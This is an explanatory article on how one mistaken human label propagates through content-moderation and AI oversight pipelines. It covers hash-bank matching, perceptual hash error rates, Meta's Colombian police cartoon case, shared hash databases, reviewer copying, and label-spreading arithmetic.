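# How one mistaken human label spreads through AI oversight pipelines

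## How a few human labels come to decide many cases

A label is a recorded human judgment about one item, such as "this post violates the rule" or "answer A is better than answer B". Online platforms use labels to decide which posts to remove, and AI developers use them to train models and check how those models behave. In both cases, people can review only a small part of the material, so engineers build oversight pipelines, which are series of steps that turn human judgments about some items into decisions or training signals for many others. A mistaken judgment goes through the same steps, so it can affect many other items too.

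A few human labels come to decide many cases because platforms handle so much content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram. European Union law requires platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content. In one recent 180-day window, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms, or roughly 245 a second. The platforms made 43% of those decisions with no person involved. Delisted shop products swell the total, but the database leaves out everything that platforms examined and did not restrict.

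AI developers face the same shortage of human attention. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that, over five months, a model checked tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) and passed about 1,000 conversations to people. By October 2026, the company had four automated layers before any human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

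Good labels also take money and time. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, and seven said that limited money and time kept them from using experts regularly. Some material also harms the people who review it. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, studied the people who classify child sexual abuse material, and found one organisation that had cut its reviewers per image from three to two, partly to protect its staff.

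### Four ways to extend a label

The simplest way is to copy the decision. A platform computes a fingerprint of each judged item, a short code derived from the image, video or text, and stores it in a list called a bank, which it then compares with new uploads. When the distance between two fingerprints falls below a chosen value, the match threshold, the system applies the old decision to the new item. This is meant to catch near-duplicates, items that differ only slightly, such as a cropped copy or a reworded sentence. One organisation that Rottier and colleagues describe takes in batches of up to 2 million files and uses matching to remove those already verified, so that reviewers see only what the bank does not contain. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 describes a similar rule for misinformation, under which accounts lose distribution for repeatedly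 sharing content that fact-checkers rated false, and also for sharing content "near-identical" to it.

A classifier carries labels further from the items that people judged. Developers train a model on labelled items until it reproduces the labels reasonably well, then run it on items that no person has seen. Training determines which features make two items alike, with no distance set by hand, and the developers may not know what those features are.

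An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a person. Its operators write the rule for judging into its instructions, often with a few human-labelled examples, and the model applies them to new cases. OpenAI, for instance, uses AI judges to analyse conversations at scale and then groups the results by theme.

The remaining method starts from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Developers train a reward model on these pairs to give the better answer a higher score, then use its scores to train another model. The original labels therefore shape answers to prompts that no labeller read.

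Each method depends on similarity between items, and each gives a label a reach, meaning the number of later decisions that would change if that label changed. With a bank, the operator can estimate reach by counting matches. Reach is harder to estimate with a trained model, because a single label among thousands may change nothing, if similar items with other labels outweigh it, or may change the decisions on a whole class of unusual cases.

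Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of average reach. According to *Report March 2025* (2025), Meta used over 150,000 fact-checking articles in the second half of 2024 to label over 27 million pieces of Facebook content in the EU and slow their spread, or about 180 pieces per article. On Instagram, over 43,000 articles covered over 1 million pieces, or about 23 each. These averages may overstate reach in the strict sense, since two articles can cover the same post, and withdrawing one of them would then change nothing. The averages also don't show how much reach varies between articles, and an article about a viral hoax presumably covers far more posts than one about a local rumour. Meta's report for the second half of 2025 gives no comparable figure.

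### What makes a label wrong

Carelessness is only one reason people dispute labels. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble. Error means the labeller did not follow the instructions, often because they were tired or skimmed for keywords. Ambiguity means the instructions leave the answer open, and impossibility means the item holds too little information. Subjectivity means the answer depends on the labeller's own values. Identity means the label came from the wrong kind of labeller, as when an AI generates a preference in a project meant to record human ones. These problems need different remedies. For example, retraining a labeller helps with error but does not fix a vague rule.

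A plain mistake is a label that the labeller would withdraw after a careful second look. Facebook moderators made one about a cartoon of Colombian police, and the company's matching system then removed copy after copy. In a reasonable disagreement, two careful people apply the same rule to the same post and reach different conclusions. Applying one of their labels to every similar case does not exactly spread an error, but it extends one side of an open question without recording that the question was open.

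A label can also be right for the original item and wrong for its copy. Suppose a fact-checker correctly rates a doctored photograph as false, and a newspaper then reprints the photograph to debunk it. The pictures match, but the label is wrong for the newspaper's copy. Better labellers would not prevent this error, because it enters when the label is copied. Much of the justification for a label can also lie outside the item. Rottier and colleagues report that police reviewers sometimes classify an image as abuse material because they recognise a known series from a recurring background or logo, even where the single image does not show explicit abuse. A fingerprint of that image does not capture the reviewers' reasoning.

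### Labelling as measurement

Several recent papers treat labelling as a kind of measurement, like scoring a psychological test. By the usual standards of measurement, labels are reliable if repeating the labelling gives the same result, and valid if they are correct. Labelling errors can likewise be random, meaning independent of each other, or systematic, meaning they go in the same direction on similar cases.

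Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write this out as a sum:

observed label = *μ* + *β* + *ρ* + *σ*

Here *μ* is the item's true label, and *β* is its difficulty, which affects everyone who looks at it. A labeller's stable habits, such as strictness or a gap in knowledge, are represented by *ρ*, and passing lapses from tiredness or distraction by *σ*. Because labels are categories rather than quantities, in practice the sum sets the probability of a correct label. Of the error terms, only *σ* behaves like random error, since difficulty recurs across similar items and habits recur across the items a person labels.

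They fitted the model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had each judged whether the second sentence of a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Error varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between rounds of labelling (0.22). The odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, which in the fitted model raises a typical annotator's chance of error from roughly 6% to roughly 35%.

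The size of that effect should be read with some caution, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the pattern of the annotations themselves, so part of the connection is built into the method. They also counted a label as wrong when it departed from the consensus, which misses any mistake that all the annotators share. Harvey and colleagues make the same objection to judging labels by agreement in general, because annotators can agree while misreading the concept in the same way.

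A second opinion can catch one reviewer's mistake, but not a misunderstanding that both reviewers share. If three reviewers each err 1% of the time, independently, a majority of them will be wrong in about 3 cases out of 10,000. If all three have misunderstood the rule, the vote changes nothing. Reviewers can easily lose their independence, for example by seeing each other's votes. Rottier and colleagues had three Dutch police experts classify 2,031 images and videos, some without sight of earlier votes and some with them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.670 when they worked blind and 0.893 when they could see previous votes. The earlier votes may have drawn attention to details that a reviewer would have missed, or reviewers may have just followed them. The two conditions also used different items. Because the study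 defined the right answer as three matching votes, it measured agreement and cannot show which set of labels was more accurate.

### The arithmetic of reach

Suppose that 10,000 human labels each decide 1,000 similar items, and that 1% of the labels are wrong. The 100 wrong labels produce 100,000 wrong decisions out of 10 million. People judging every item separately with the same 1% error rate would also make about 100,000 mistakes, but those mistakes would be spread out, with about 10 in each group of 1,000 similar items. When labels are copied, all the mistakes fall in 100 groups, where every item gets the same wrong decision, and the other 9,900 groups have none.

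| | People judge all 10 million items | 10,000 labels decide 1,000 items each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Typical chance variation in that total | about 315 | about 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions within one group of 1,000 | about 10 | usually none; in 1 group out of 100, all 1,000 |
| Groups where most decisions are wrong | practically none | about 100 |

The second row assumes that each judgment has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. With 10 million separate judgments, the standard deviation of the total number of errors is √(10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 315. With 10,000 judgments each used 1,000 times, it is 1,000 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10,000. This is about 32 times larger because the pipeline has made only 10,000 independent judgments.

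Scattered errors are fairly easy to catch or outweigh. A moderator who compares copies of a picture will notice the one that got a different decision, and a model trained on all the decisions has 990 right answers in its data for every 10 wrong ones. Inside a block, every copy has the same wrong decision, so comparing copies reveals nothing. A tired reviewer's random mistake becomes systematic once a machine repeats it. Extending labels therefore need not raise the average error rate, but it produces groups of identical errors, which do not average out. This clustering also complicates audits that check only a sample of decisions.

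In practice, labels do not all decide the same number of items. Suppose one of the 10,000 labels decides a million items, a tenth of the total, while the other 9,999 decide about 900 each, and 100 labels are still wrong. If the label that decides a million items is correct, about 90,000 decisions are wrong, or 0.9%. If that label is wrong, about 1.09 million decisions are wrong, or 10.9%. It has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the error rate still averages 1% over many runs, but in any single run it is either about 0.9% or about 10.9%. The second outcome has twelve times as many wrong decisions as the first, but someone who knew only the share of wrong labels could not tell which had occurred, because that share is 1% in both.

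If label *k* has reach *r*ₖ, and *e*ₖ is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right, the error rate among decisions is Σ*r*ₖ*e*ₖ / Σ*r*ₖ. This equals the share of wrong labels only if wrong labels have, on average, the same reach as right ones. Ambiguous items attract more labelling errors, and if jokes and half-truths also get copied more than most posts, the error rate among decisions will exceed the rate among labels. But a platform that needs 10,000 labels instead of 10 million can afford several reviewers for each, and can give the most care to the items that spread furthest. This extra care is the best argument for extending labels, though the extra reviewers mostly remove random error. Correct labels can also lead to wrong decisions, when the match threshold is loose or a copy appears in a new context, and a count of wrong labels misses these errors.

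### Data cascades

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) call the wider pattern data cascades, which they define as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, they interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of those practitioners, 92% had been through at least one cascade, and 45.3% had been through two or more in a given project. These percentages come from a recruited group describing its own work in areas such as health and conservation, so they are not a rate for AI projects in general. Data cascades can also start with problems other than wrong labels. In one example, developers trained a model on clean images to detect eye disease, and it failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them.

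Cascades are relevant to labels because they were discovered late. They gave few early signs and surfaced far downstream, although more deliberate care with the data could have prevented most of them. Rottier and colleagues apply the concept to banks of fingerprints made from abuse material. Organisations share these fingerprints across providers and borders, so one false positive can cause detection errors at companies whose staff never saw the image. They infer this from how the banks work, and their study did not count such cases.

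The people who make the labels often have trouble seeing how many cases those labels decide. *Accountability in name only* (2026), which draws on a survey of expert fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that fact-checkers have limited insight into how their work influences what platforms do. A fact-checker in that position has little way of telling whether a rating affected 20 posts or 200,000, or which of the week's ratings most needed a second look.

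## Matching near-duplicates against a bank of human decisions

Matching is the most literal way to extend a label to other items. Much of what the public knows about Meta's version comes from *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Meta told the Board that its ordinary content reviewers pick out items to add to its banks. Each bank holds the fingerprints, or hashes, of items judged under one policy or part of a policy, such as the ban on supporting criminal organisations.

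The bank's settings determine what happens after a match. The system can delete the post, put a warning screen over it, or ignore it if reviewers banked the original as harmless. It can also show the banked decision to a reviewer looking at the new post. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also scan posts already on the site, so a new bank entry can take down an old post.

### Fingerprints and distances

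The simplest fingerprint is an exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, which changes completely if one pixel changes. An entry in a bank of exact hashes matches only identical files, which limits the harm from a wrong entry but also makes a correct one less useful. One expert whom Rottier and colleagues interviewed about child sexual abuse material pointed out that even a Snapchat filter creates a new hash.

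Perceptual hashes stay the same, or nearly the same, when a picture changes slightly. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the usual steps in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. Software shrinks the picture to a standard size, often converts it to grey, measures features such as average colour or the change in brightness from place to place, and writes the result as a string of bits. A common way to compare two strings is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ.

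Suppose a simplified version of the software divides a picture into eight cells and writes 1 for each cell brighter than the picture's average and 0 for each darker one. If the cells have brightness 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 70, 50 and 90, the average is 110 and the hash is 11001000. Brightening the whole picture by 20 also raises the average by 20, so the hash does not change. Adding a white logo to the last cell changes the last bit to 1.

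| Picture | Hash | Hamming distance from the banked picture |
|---|---|---|
| Banked picture | 11001000 | 0 |
| Brighter copy | 11001000 | 0 |
| Copy with a white logo | 11001001 | 1 |
| Tightly cropped copy | 10011001 | 3 |
| Unrelated picture | 01101010 | 3 |

With the match threshold at 2, the system matches the brighter copy and the copy with the logo but misses the cropped one. At a threshold of 4, it matches the cropped copy but also the unrelated picture. No threshold can separate those two, because they are equally far from the banked picture. Real hashes are much longer, which separates copies from unrelated pictures better, but some overlap remains.

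A third kind of fingerprint is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture. It reflects what the picture shows more than how its pixels are arranged, so two different photographs of the same politician can have similar embeddings even if their perceptual hashes are very different.

In *PIXELMOD*, Paudel, Ling and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on pictures from Twitter (now X) about the 2020 US presidential election. They took 50 pictures, searched an index of 19.7 million for similar ones, and checked the results by hand, which left 9,785 true matches. A true match had to show the same picture with similar words on it. In the table, precision is the share of retrieved pictures that were true matches, and recall is the share of true matches that the method found.

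| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| pHash (64 bits), threshold 6 | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| pHash (64 bits), threshold 8 | 99.1% | 70.7% |
| PDQ (256 bits), threshold 32 | 99.2% | 79.8% |
| PDQ (256 bits), threshold 40 | 97.5% | 83.8% |
| Embedding from Inception v3 | 67.9% | 87.8% |
| Embedding from ResNet-152 | 44.0% | 96.2% |

At the strictest setting, pHash was almost never wrong but missed about 40% of the matches. The ResNet-152 embedding missed few, but more than half of what it returned was wrong, because it tended to group any pictures of the same people. The recall figures are probably too high for every method, because Paudel and colleagues built their list of true matches from what pHash and PDQ returned at their loosest settings. A copy that both hashes missed therefore does not count as missed.

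Platforms usually treat a missed copy as an error and set the threshold to limit such misses. But if the banked label is wrong, each missed copy is a post that avoids a wrong decision, and a looser threshold spreads the mistake to more posts. The operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which entries are wrong. It could use a strict threshold for entries that only one person has checked and a looser one for entries upheld in several reviews, though the sources on Meta's banks do not describe this.

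### False matches between faces

A match can also be false when the original label is right. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often this happens by chance with unaltered photographs. They took 202,599 pictures of celebrities' faces and compared every pair, about 20 billion in all. The hashes they tested included PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed and many companies use to find child sexual abuse material. For PhotoDNA, they measured the straight-line distance between hashes instead of counting differing bits, so its thresholds are on a different scale.

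At a threshold of 150, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match between different faces, and PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the pictures it should have matched. At 175, the misses fell to 17.8%, but the false matches rose to 32. Earlier research had recommended thresholds in this range because it found that they gave no false matches and missed under 1% of copies. The new miss rates may be somewhat too high for plain re-uploads, since Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also expected matches between photographs taken in very similar poses.

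They also tested NeuralHash, which Apple developed for a scanning plan it later withdrew. Counting only identical hashes as matches, they found 12 false matches among the same faces, and 270 when they blurred the pictures heavily. Neither NeuralHash nor PhotoDNA gave any false matches on a separate set of pictures without people.

Faces are harder to tell apart because many share the features that the hash records. On varied pictures, each of NeuralHash's 96 bits was 1 about half the time. On faces, 30 of the bits leaned clearly towards 1 or 0, and some pairs of bits tended to change together, so the hash held less than 96 bits of information. From the number of false matches, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimated that it distinguished faces about as well as an ideal 31-bit hash.

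These results look very different from a widely repeated estimate that PhotoDNA gives a false match no more than once in 50 billion. Part of the difference is that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report the share of pictures that falsely match at least one other picture in the set, rather than the rate per pair. Per pair, one false match in 20 billion is fairly close to one in 50 billion, and a single false match is too little evidence to tell those rates apart. At a threshold of 175, the rate is about one pair in 640 million, which is clearly worse.

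But the system compares each upload with everything in the bank, so an upload's chance of a false match is higher than the rate per pair. In Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's model, a face compared with 10 million others has about a 0.05% chance of a false match at 150 (roughly one upload in 2,000) and a 1.6% chance at 175 (roughly one in 60). Several of the organisations that Rottier and colleagues studied hold between 2 million and 10 million items, and one holds more.

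Those odds assume that both the bank and the uploads consist of faces like those in the test, which were mostly frontal portraits. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to real abuse material, and Microsoft has not disclosed its threshold. Operators can also require more than one match before flagging an account. Apple's engineers said publicly that their system would have needed around 30. This rule protects people from chance matches and from a single wrong entry in the bank, but it does not help a platform that has to decide on each post separately.

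### The Colombian police cartoon

The best-documented mistaken bank entry involved identical copies, so a stricter matching threshold would not have prevented it. In September 2020, during protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers with batons kicking and beating a bleeding person on the ground. A Meta reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank meant for criminal organisations, and in January 2022 the matching system removed the comment. By then it had three views and no user reports.

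The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal, this time citing its rule on violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong. It restored the comment about a month after removing it, once the Oversight Board had selected the case.

The comment was 16 months old, but the reviewer may have made the mistaken bank entry shortly before the removal, since some banks scan existing posts and the Board gave no date for the entry. The case therefore shows that a new label can affect old posts, but it does not show how long the wrong entry stayed in the bank.

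Meta told the Board that, for banks of this kind, "two reviewers must agree on one decision" before an item is added. The Board did not explain how a cartoon criticising the police passed this check. Two reviewers may have misread it in the same way, the second may have relied on the first, or the process may not have worked as Meta described.

Users appealed 215 of the removals, and in 210 of those appeals reviewers decided that the cartoon broke no rule. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the bank entry in place, so the system continued to remove other copies. The other five appeals failed even though they concerned the same picture. The user whose case reached the Board was presumably among those five.

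Meta also had alerts for this situation, including one for banked items with many successful appeals. That alert reached an engineering team around the time of the removal, but a month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the entry or taken it out of the bank. The Board could not determine whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for judging the content.

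The Board's decision does not give the total number of removals because Meta, after a long process to verify the figure, barred the Board from publishing it. Meta said the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The Board wrote only that the number was significant, even for a company of Meta's size. The label caused at least 215 removals, the number that were appealed. The total would be about 2,150 if one affected user in ten appealed, and about 21,500 if one in a hundred did. The 98% success rate of these appeals can't be generalized to the whole bank, since all 215 were about one cartoon.

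The Board asked Meta to recheck entries that lead to many successful appeals, to limit how long a recheck may take, and to publish error rates for its banks under each policy. At the time, Meta monitored individual banks for rising errors but had no single measure of their accuracy.

Another incident from the same period affected far more posts, though less is known about it. In a comment to the Board on the cartoon case, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital-rights organisation, noted that Meta had restored more than 413,000 pieces of content after "a bug in [its] media-matching technology". Meta called this a software fault, so it may not have involved a mistaken human label, but it suggests that a single fault in a matching system can affect hundreds of thousands of posts.

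### The same picture in a different post

The cartoon broke no rule, so the banked label was wrong for every copy. For many other pictures, the right decision changes from post to post. The Center for Democracy & Technology gives the example of a photograph of people killed in a terrorist attack, which has the same hash whether a user posts it to praise the attack or a journalist posts it as news. The organisation considers matching better suited to child sexual abuse material, which is generally illegal to share whatever the context.

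Paudel and colleagues found several versions of this problem in Twitter's warning labels. In their opening example, three tweets used an identical election map to tell the same false story about voting servers seized in Germany. The map supposedly showed Donald Trump winning by a landslide. Twitter had put a warning on only one of the tweets. Matching would have helped here because the context was the same.

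Tweets with near-duplicates of pictures from labelled tweets often carried no warning. A search starting from 959 misleading pictures in tweets that Twitter had labelled found 40,244 tweets with pictures that matched in both appearance and wording. Twitter had put warnings on 2,950 of them, or about 7%. The search did not examine what each user had written around the picture, so there may have been good reasons to leave some of the rest without a warning. That probably doesn't explain most of the gap, but it means the remaining 93% is not strictly an error rate.

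Other pictures looked alike but made different claims. One carried the words "Fraud. The Biggest Disgrace In Our History". Ordinary image matching linked it to a similar picture with no claim about the election, and to another that showed Fox News projecting a win for Joe Biden. The warning on the first picture was correct, but copying it to the other two would have been a mistake.

Paudel and colleagues also found correct warnings on tweets whose pictures were harmless. A user might write a false claim about the election and attach a popular cartoon frog. Twitter's warning applied to the whole tweet, and the record didn't show whether the text or the picture had prompted it. From 4,267 labelled tweets, Paudel and colleagues kept only the 959 whose pictures were relevant to false election claims. The share of relevant pictures is uncertain, because 186 of the first 200 they checked were relevant,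 which is hard to reconcile with the final count. But a platform that added the picture from every labelled post to its bank would clearly risk putting warnings on every later use of the frog.

PIXELMOD, the system Paudel and colleagues built, adds a second test. It finds pictures with similar PDQ hashes, using a very loose threshold of 90, then reads the words printed on each picture and discards those whose words differ too much. In a check on 50 of the misleading pictures, about 1% of what it returned was wrong and it missed about 2% of the matches. The printed words are enough to distinguish the fraud picture from the Fox News one. They do not help when a newspaper reprints the misleading map in full to debunk it, because the map and its words are unchanged. Paudel and colleagues recommend that people check the matches before a platform labels anything.

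### One entry at many companies

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry group, runs a shared database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. The database covered about 390,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2025). EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that a mistaken classification in this database "echoes across social media platforms". Child-protection organisations also share lists of hashes, and one of these, kept by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), has had an outside audit.

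Each GIFCT member decides what to do about content that matches a shared hash, and members can record that they disagree with a label. How far an error spreads therefore depends on how many members act on matches without checking them. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* warns that smaller platforms have less capacity to review the material behind shared signals. Standards for adding hashes also vary. Rottier and colleagues describe one shared database that has no fixed review process, so members add hashes directly and rely on other members to dispute the bad ones.

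EFF's argument is a reasonable inference from how the database works, but EFF does not say how many companies acted on a particular wrong entry. Better-documented examples come from copyright and computer security.

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploads with reference files that rights holders supply. The human judgment is the rights holder's claim of ownership, and the rights holder has an interest in the outcome. YouTube reports that one bad reference file can affect hundreds or even thousands of videos. In one case, a news channel supplied a broadcast that contained public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover. The system then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own. In another example, the owner of a talk show submits a full episode that includes a clip from a guest's film, and the system makes a claim against the film-maker's official upload.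 The ownership claim is correct for most of the episode but wrong for the clip.

YouTube recorded about 1.02 billion Content ID claims in the second half of 2023. Uploaders disputed 4.2 million of them, or 0.41%, and won 2.8 million of those disputes. Neither figure gives the rate of wrong claims, because many uploaders who could have objected may not have bothered, and an uploader also wins if the claimant does not reply within 30 days. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports a similar pace for the following year, so even a very low error rate would mean a large number of wrong claims. YouTube can undo wrong claims in bulk, because when it removes a reference file, it releases every claim based on that file.

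Antivirus companies have spread false labels by copying each other. Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, describes an experiment by a German computer magazine. The magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a service that runs many companies' scanners on a file and shows the results. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. The experiment covers only one file, but it is unusually direct evidence that a false label can spread between companies, because the magazine knew the file was harmless.

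Product tests encouraged copying. A company that failed to flag a file in the test set lost marks, even if the file did not belong there, so agreeing with competitors was safer. Kalkuhl and Harley, who worked for Kaspersky and its competitor ESET, argued for tests that run programs and observe them, using small sets of properly checked samples. Copying seems to have been widespread. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites research that reached this conclusion by modelling which scanners change their detections to match others.

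When 20 scanners flag a file, some of the verdicts may trace back to one decision, and others may come from products that license the same detection engine. A user may still take them as 20 separate opinions. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines scanner results into a single name for a piece of malware, tries to correct for this by counting related products as one vote when they agree. It relies largely on known business relationships, so it can miss copying between companies with no formal connection.

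### How much a second reviewer helps

Meta's two-reviewer rule and the vote across antivirus scanners both depend on the reviewers or scanners making their mistakes independently. Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly calls 5% of harmless items violations, and an item enters the bank only if both call it a violation. If their mistakes are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmless items enter the bank. If the second reviewer instead copies the first in half of cases and judges independently in the other half, the rate rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.25%, or about 2.6%, more than ten times as high.

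In general, if each reviewer errs at rate *e* and the second copies the first in a share *c* of cases, both are wrong at the rate

*e* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *e*)

The next table uses *e* = 5% and assumes that reviewers are equally likely to err in either direction.

| Share of cases where the second reviewer copies | Both wrong | Reviewers agree | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
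| 0% | 0.25% | 90.5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 1.4% | 92.9% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 95.3% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |

As copying increases, the reviewers agree more often, but their agreement becomes less reliable. A manager who saw only the third column might think the process was improving.

Adding reviewers does not fully compensate for copying. If a second and a third reviewer each copy the first in half of cases, all three are wrong on about 1.4% of harmless items. Two reviewers who work independently are both wrong on only 0.25%, and they cost less than three.

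Hiding earlier votes prevents copying but does not guarantee independent errors, because some items mislead almost everyone. Suppose 90% of harmless items are clear, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are ambiguous, with an error rate of 41%. The average error rate is still 5%. But two reviewers who never see each other's votes will both be wrong about 1.7% of the time, almost seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. Nearly all of those shared mistakes will be on ambiguous items.

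Requiring reviewers to agree also keeps more real violations out of the bank. If each reviewer independently misses 5% of real violations, requiring two to agree keeps out 9.75% of them, and requiring three to agree keeps out 14.3%. For child sexual abuse material, that means more copies stay in circulation.

The Dutch police experiment by Rottier and colleagues, of Delft University of Technology, gives some idea of how being able to see earlier votes affects reviewers in practice. One expert had already classified all 2,031 items. Two more experts classified them as child sexual abuse material, animal pornography or "other", judging 1,000 blind and 1,031 with earlier votes available in a separate tab.

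Raw agreement was 89.4% in the blind part and 97.1% in the other. The chance-corrected scores of 0.670 and 0.893 are values of Cohen's kappa, whose formula is

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each category. Working backwards from the published figures, chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement in the blind part and 73% in the other. This is why an 89.4% match rate corresponds to a kappa of only 0.670.

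Almost all of the improvement came from images, where kappa rose from 0.601 to 0.893. For videos it rose only from 0.812 to 0.829. Videos give reviewers more evidence, so earlier votes seem to have mattered most where the evidence was weakest. Unsure reviewers may have deferred to the earlier vote, but the vote may also have given them useful information, such as that a colleague had recognized a known series.

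The reviewers' own accounts support both. One admitted to checking what others had answered in doubtful cases, and said that it mattered whether they trusted the colleague. Reviewers also insisted that they would not follow a vote they could not defend in court. Agreement between the two experts varied slightly with voting order, from 96.2% of cases when one of them, reviewer A, voted second to 98.0% when reviewer A voted third. This suggests that some people are more easily influenced than others, although with a p-value of 0.042 the difference could also be chance.

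In the part where votes were visible, at least one of the three reviewers still dissented on about 8% of files. (The percentage is approximate because the published counts, 1,257 agreements and 126 disagreements, add up to ten more than the 1,373 files in that part.) The two later experts differed from each other on only 37 files, so they both appear to have disagreed with the first reviewer on most of the disputed files. This is some evidence that they did not simply copy the original vote, though they may still have influenced each other.

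The 8% is a rate of disagreement, though Rottier and colleagues discuss it as if it could be a rate of false positives. In any given case the dissenter may be the one who is wrong, and the figure leaves out every mistake that all three reviewers shared. The police system did not give access to the first votes in the blind part, so there is no equivalent figure for three reviewers who worked separately.

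Higher agreement therefore need not mean higher accuracy. To measure accuracy, researchers would need items whose correct classification is known independently of the votes, for example because a police investigation identified the people shown. They could then compare blind and visible voting on those items.

Organisations disagree about how much review is enough. One in the study requires three votes and hides how earlier reviewers voted. Another dropped its third reviewer after an internal evaluation found little added value, but its reviewers can see earlier votes, which would make a third review look less useful than it would be if done independently. Rottier and colleagues recommend three blind reviews for material that may be used in prosecutions, and usually two for hashes used in automated takedowns, with reviewers flagging doubtful items for more colleagues to check. This would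 spare staff from viewing clear cases a third time. But reviewers won't flag an item they mislabel without any doubt, which may be how the Colombian cartoon got into the bank.

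## How a wrong label spreads when a classifier is trained

A bank applies an old decision only to near-duplicates, but a trained classifier classifies every item it receives, including items unlike anything a person has labelled. A wrong label can therefore affect posts that no matching system would connect to the mislabelled one. How far the error spreads depends largely on the labels given to similar items.

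### Label spreading

Label spreading, a method from 2003, lies somewhere between matching and training. Software builds a graph that links similar items. People label a few of the items, called seeds, and the software passes those labels along the links until every item has a score. van Betteray, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Multigrid Acceleration for Efficient Label Spreading*, give the final scores as

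*F* = (1 − *α*)(*I* − *αS*)⁻¹*Y*

*Y* is a table of the human labels, with a row for each item and a column for each class. It has a 1 where a person put an item in a class and zeros elsewhere. *S* holds the similarities between items, each divided by the square root of the product of the two items' total similarities so that items with many neighbours don't dominate. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of an item's score comes from its neighbours rather than from its own label, if it has one. *I* is the identity matrix, and the exponent −1 means a matrix inverse. *F* holds the final scores, and each item goes to the class where it scores highest.

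The same result comes from repeating a simple step:

*F*(*t* + 1) = *αSF*(*t*) + (1 − *α*)*Y*

At each step, an item's new score is the sum of its neighbours' current scores, scaled by *α*, and a little of its own original label. The formula with the inverse gives the values at which the scores stop changing.

Suppose a platform has four near-identical copies of a harmless cartoon, each with similarity 1 to the other three, and *α* is 0.9. Every copy has three neighbours, so each entry of *S* between two copies is 1/3. With only two classes, a single column is enough, using +1 for "harmless" and −1 for "violation". A reviewer looks at one copy and wrongly labels it a violation. After one step, that copy has a score of −0.1 and the other three have −0.3. After two steps, the scores are −0.37 and −0.21. They settle at −0.31 and −0.23, so all four copies count as violations even though the reviewer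 looked at only one.

| Human labels on the four copies | Score of the wrongly labelled copy | Score of each correctly labelled copy | Score of each unlabelled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | −0.31 | none | −0.23 |
| One wrong, one right | −0.08 | +0.08 | 0 |
| One wrong, two right | +0.15 | +0.31 | +0.23 |

With two correct labels nearby, even the wrongly labelled copy ends up with the correct label. The older label propagation method keeps every seed at its original label, so the wrong copy would stay wrong and continue to influence its neighbours. *Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2021), a review of these methods, lists the ability to change a seed's label as an advantage when some seeds are mistaken. This ability helps only if other seeds are close enough to outweigh the mistaken one.

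The formula also measures how far a label's influence extends. *Identifying noisy labels with a transductive semi-supervised leave-one-out filter* (2020) calls (*I* − *αS*)⁻¹ the propagation matrix, because its entry for items *i* and *j* is the amount of label information that *i* receives from *j*. The column for one seed therefore lists that seed's influence on every item in the graph. Influence along a path of *k* links is multiplied by *α*ᵏ. After ten links, 35% of it remains when *α* is 0.9, and 90% when *α* is 0.99.

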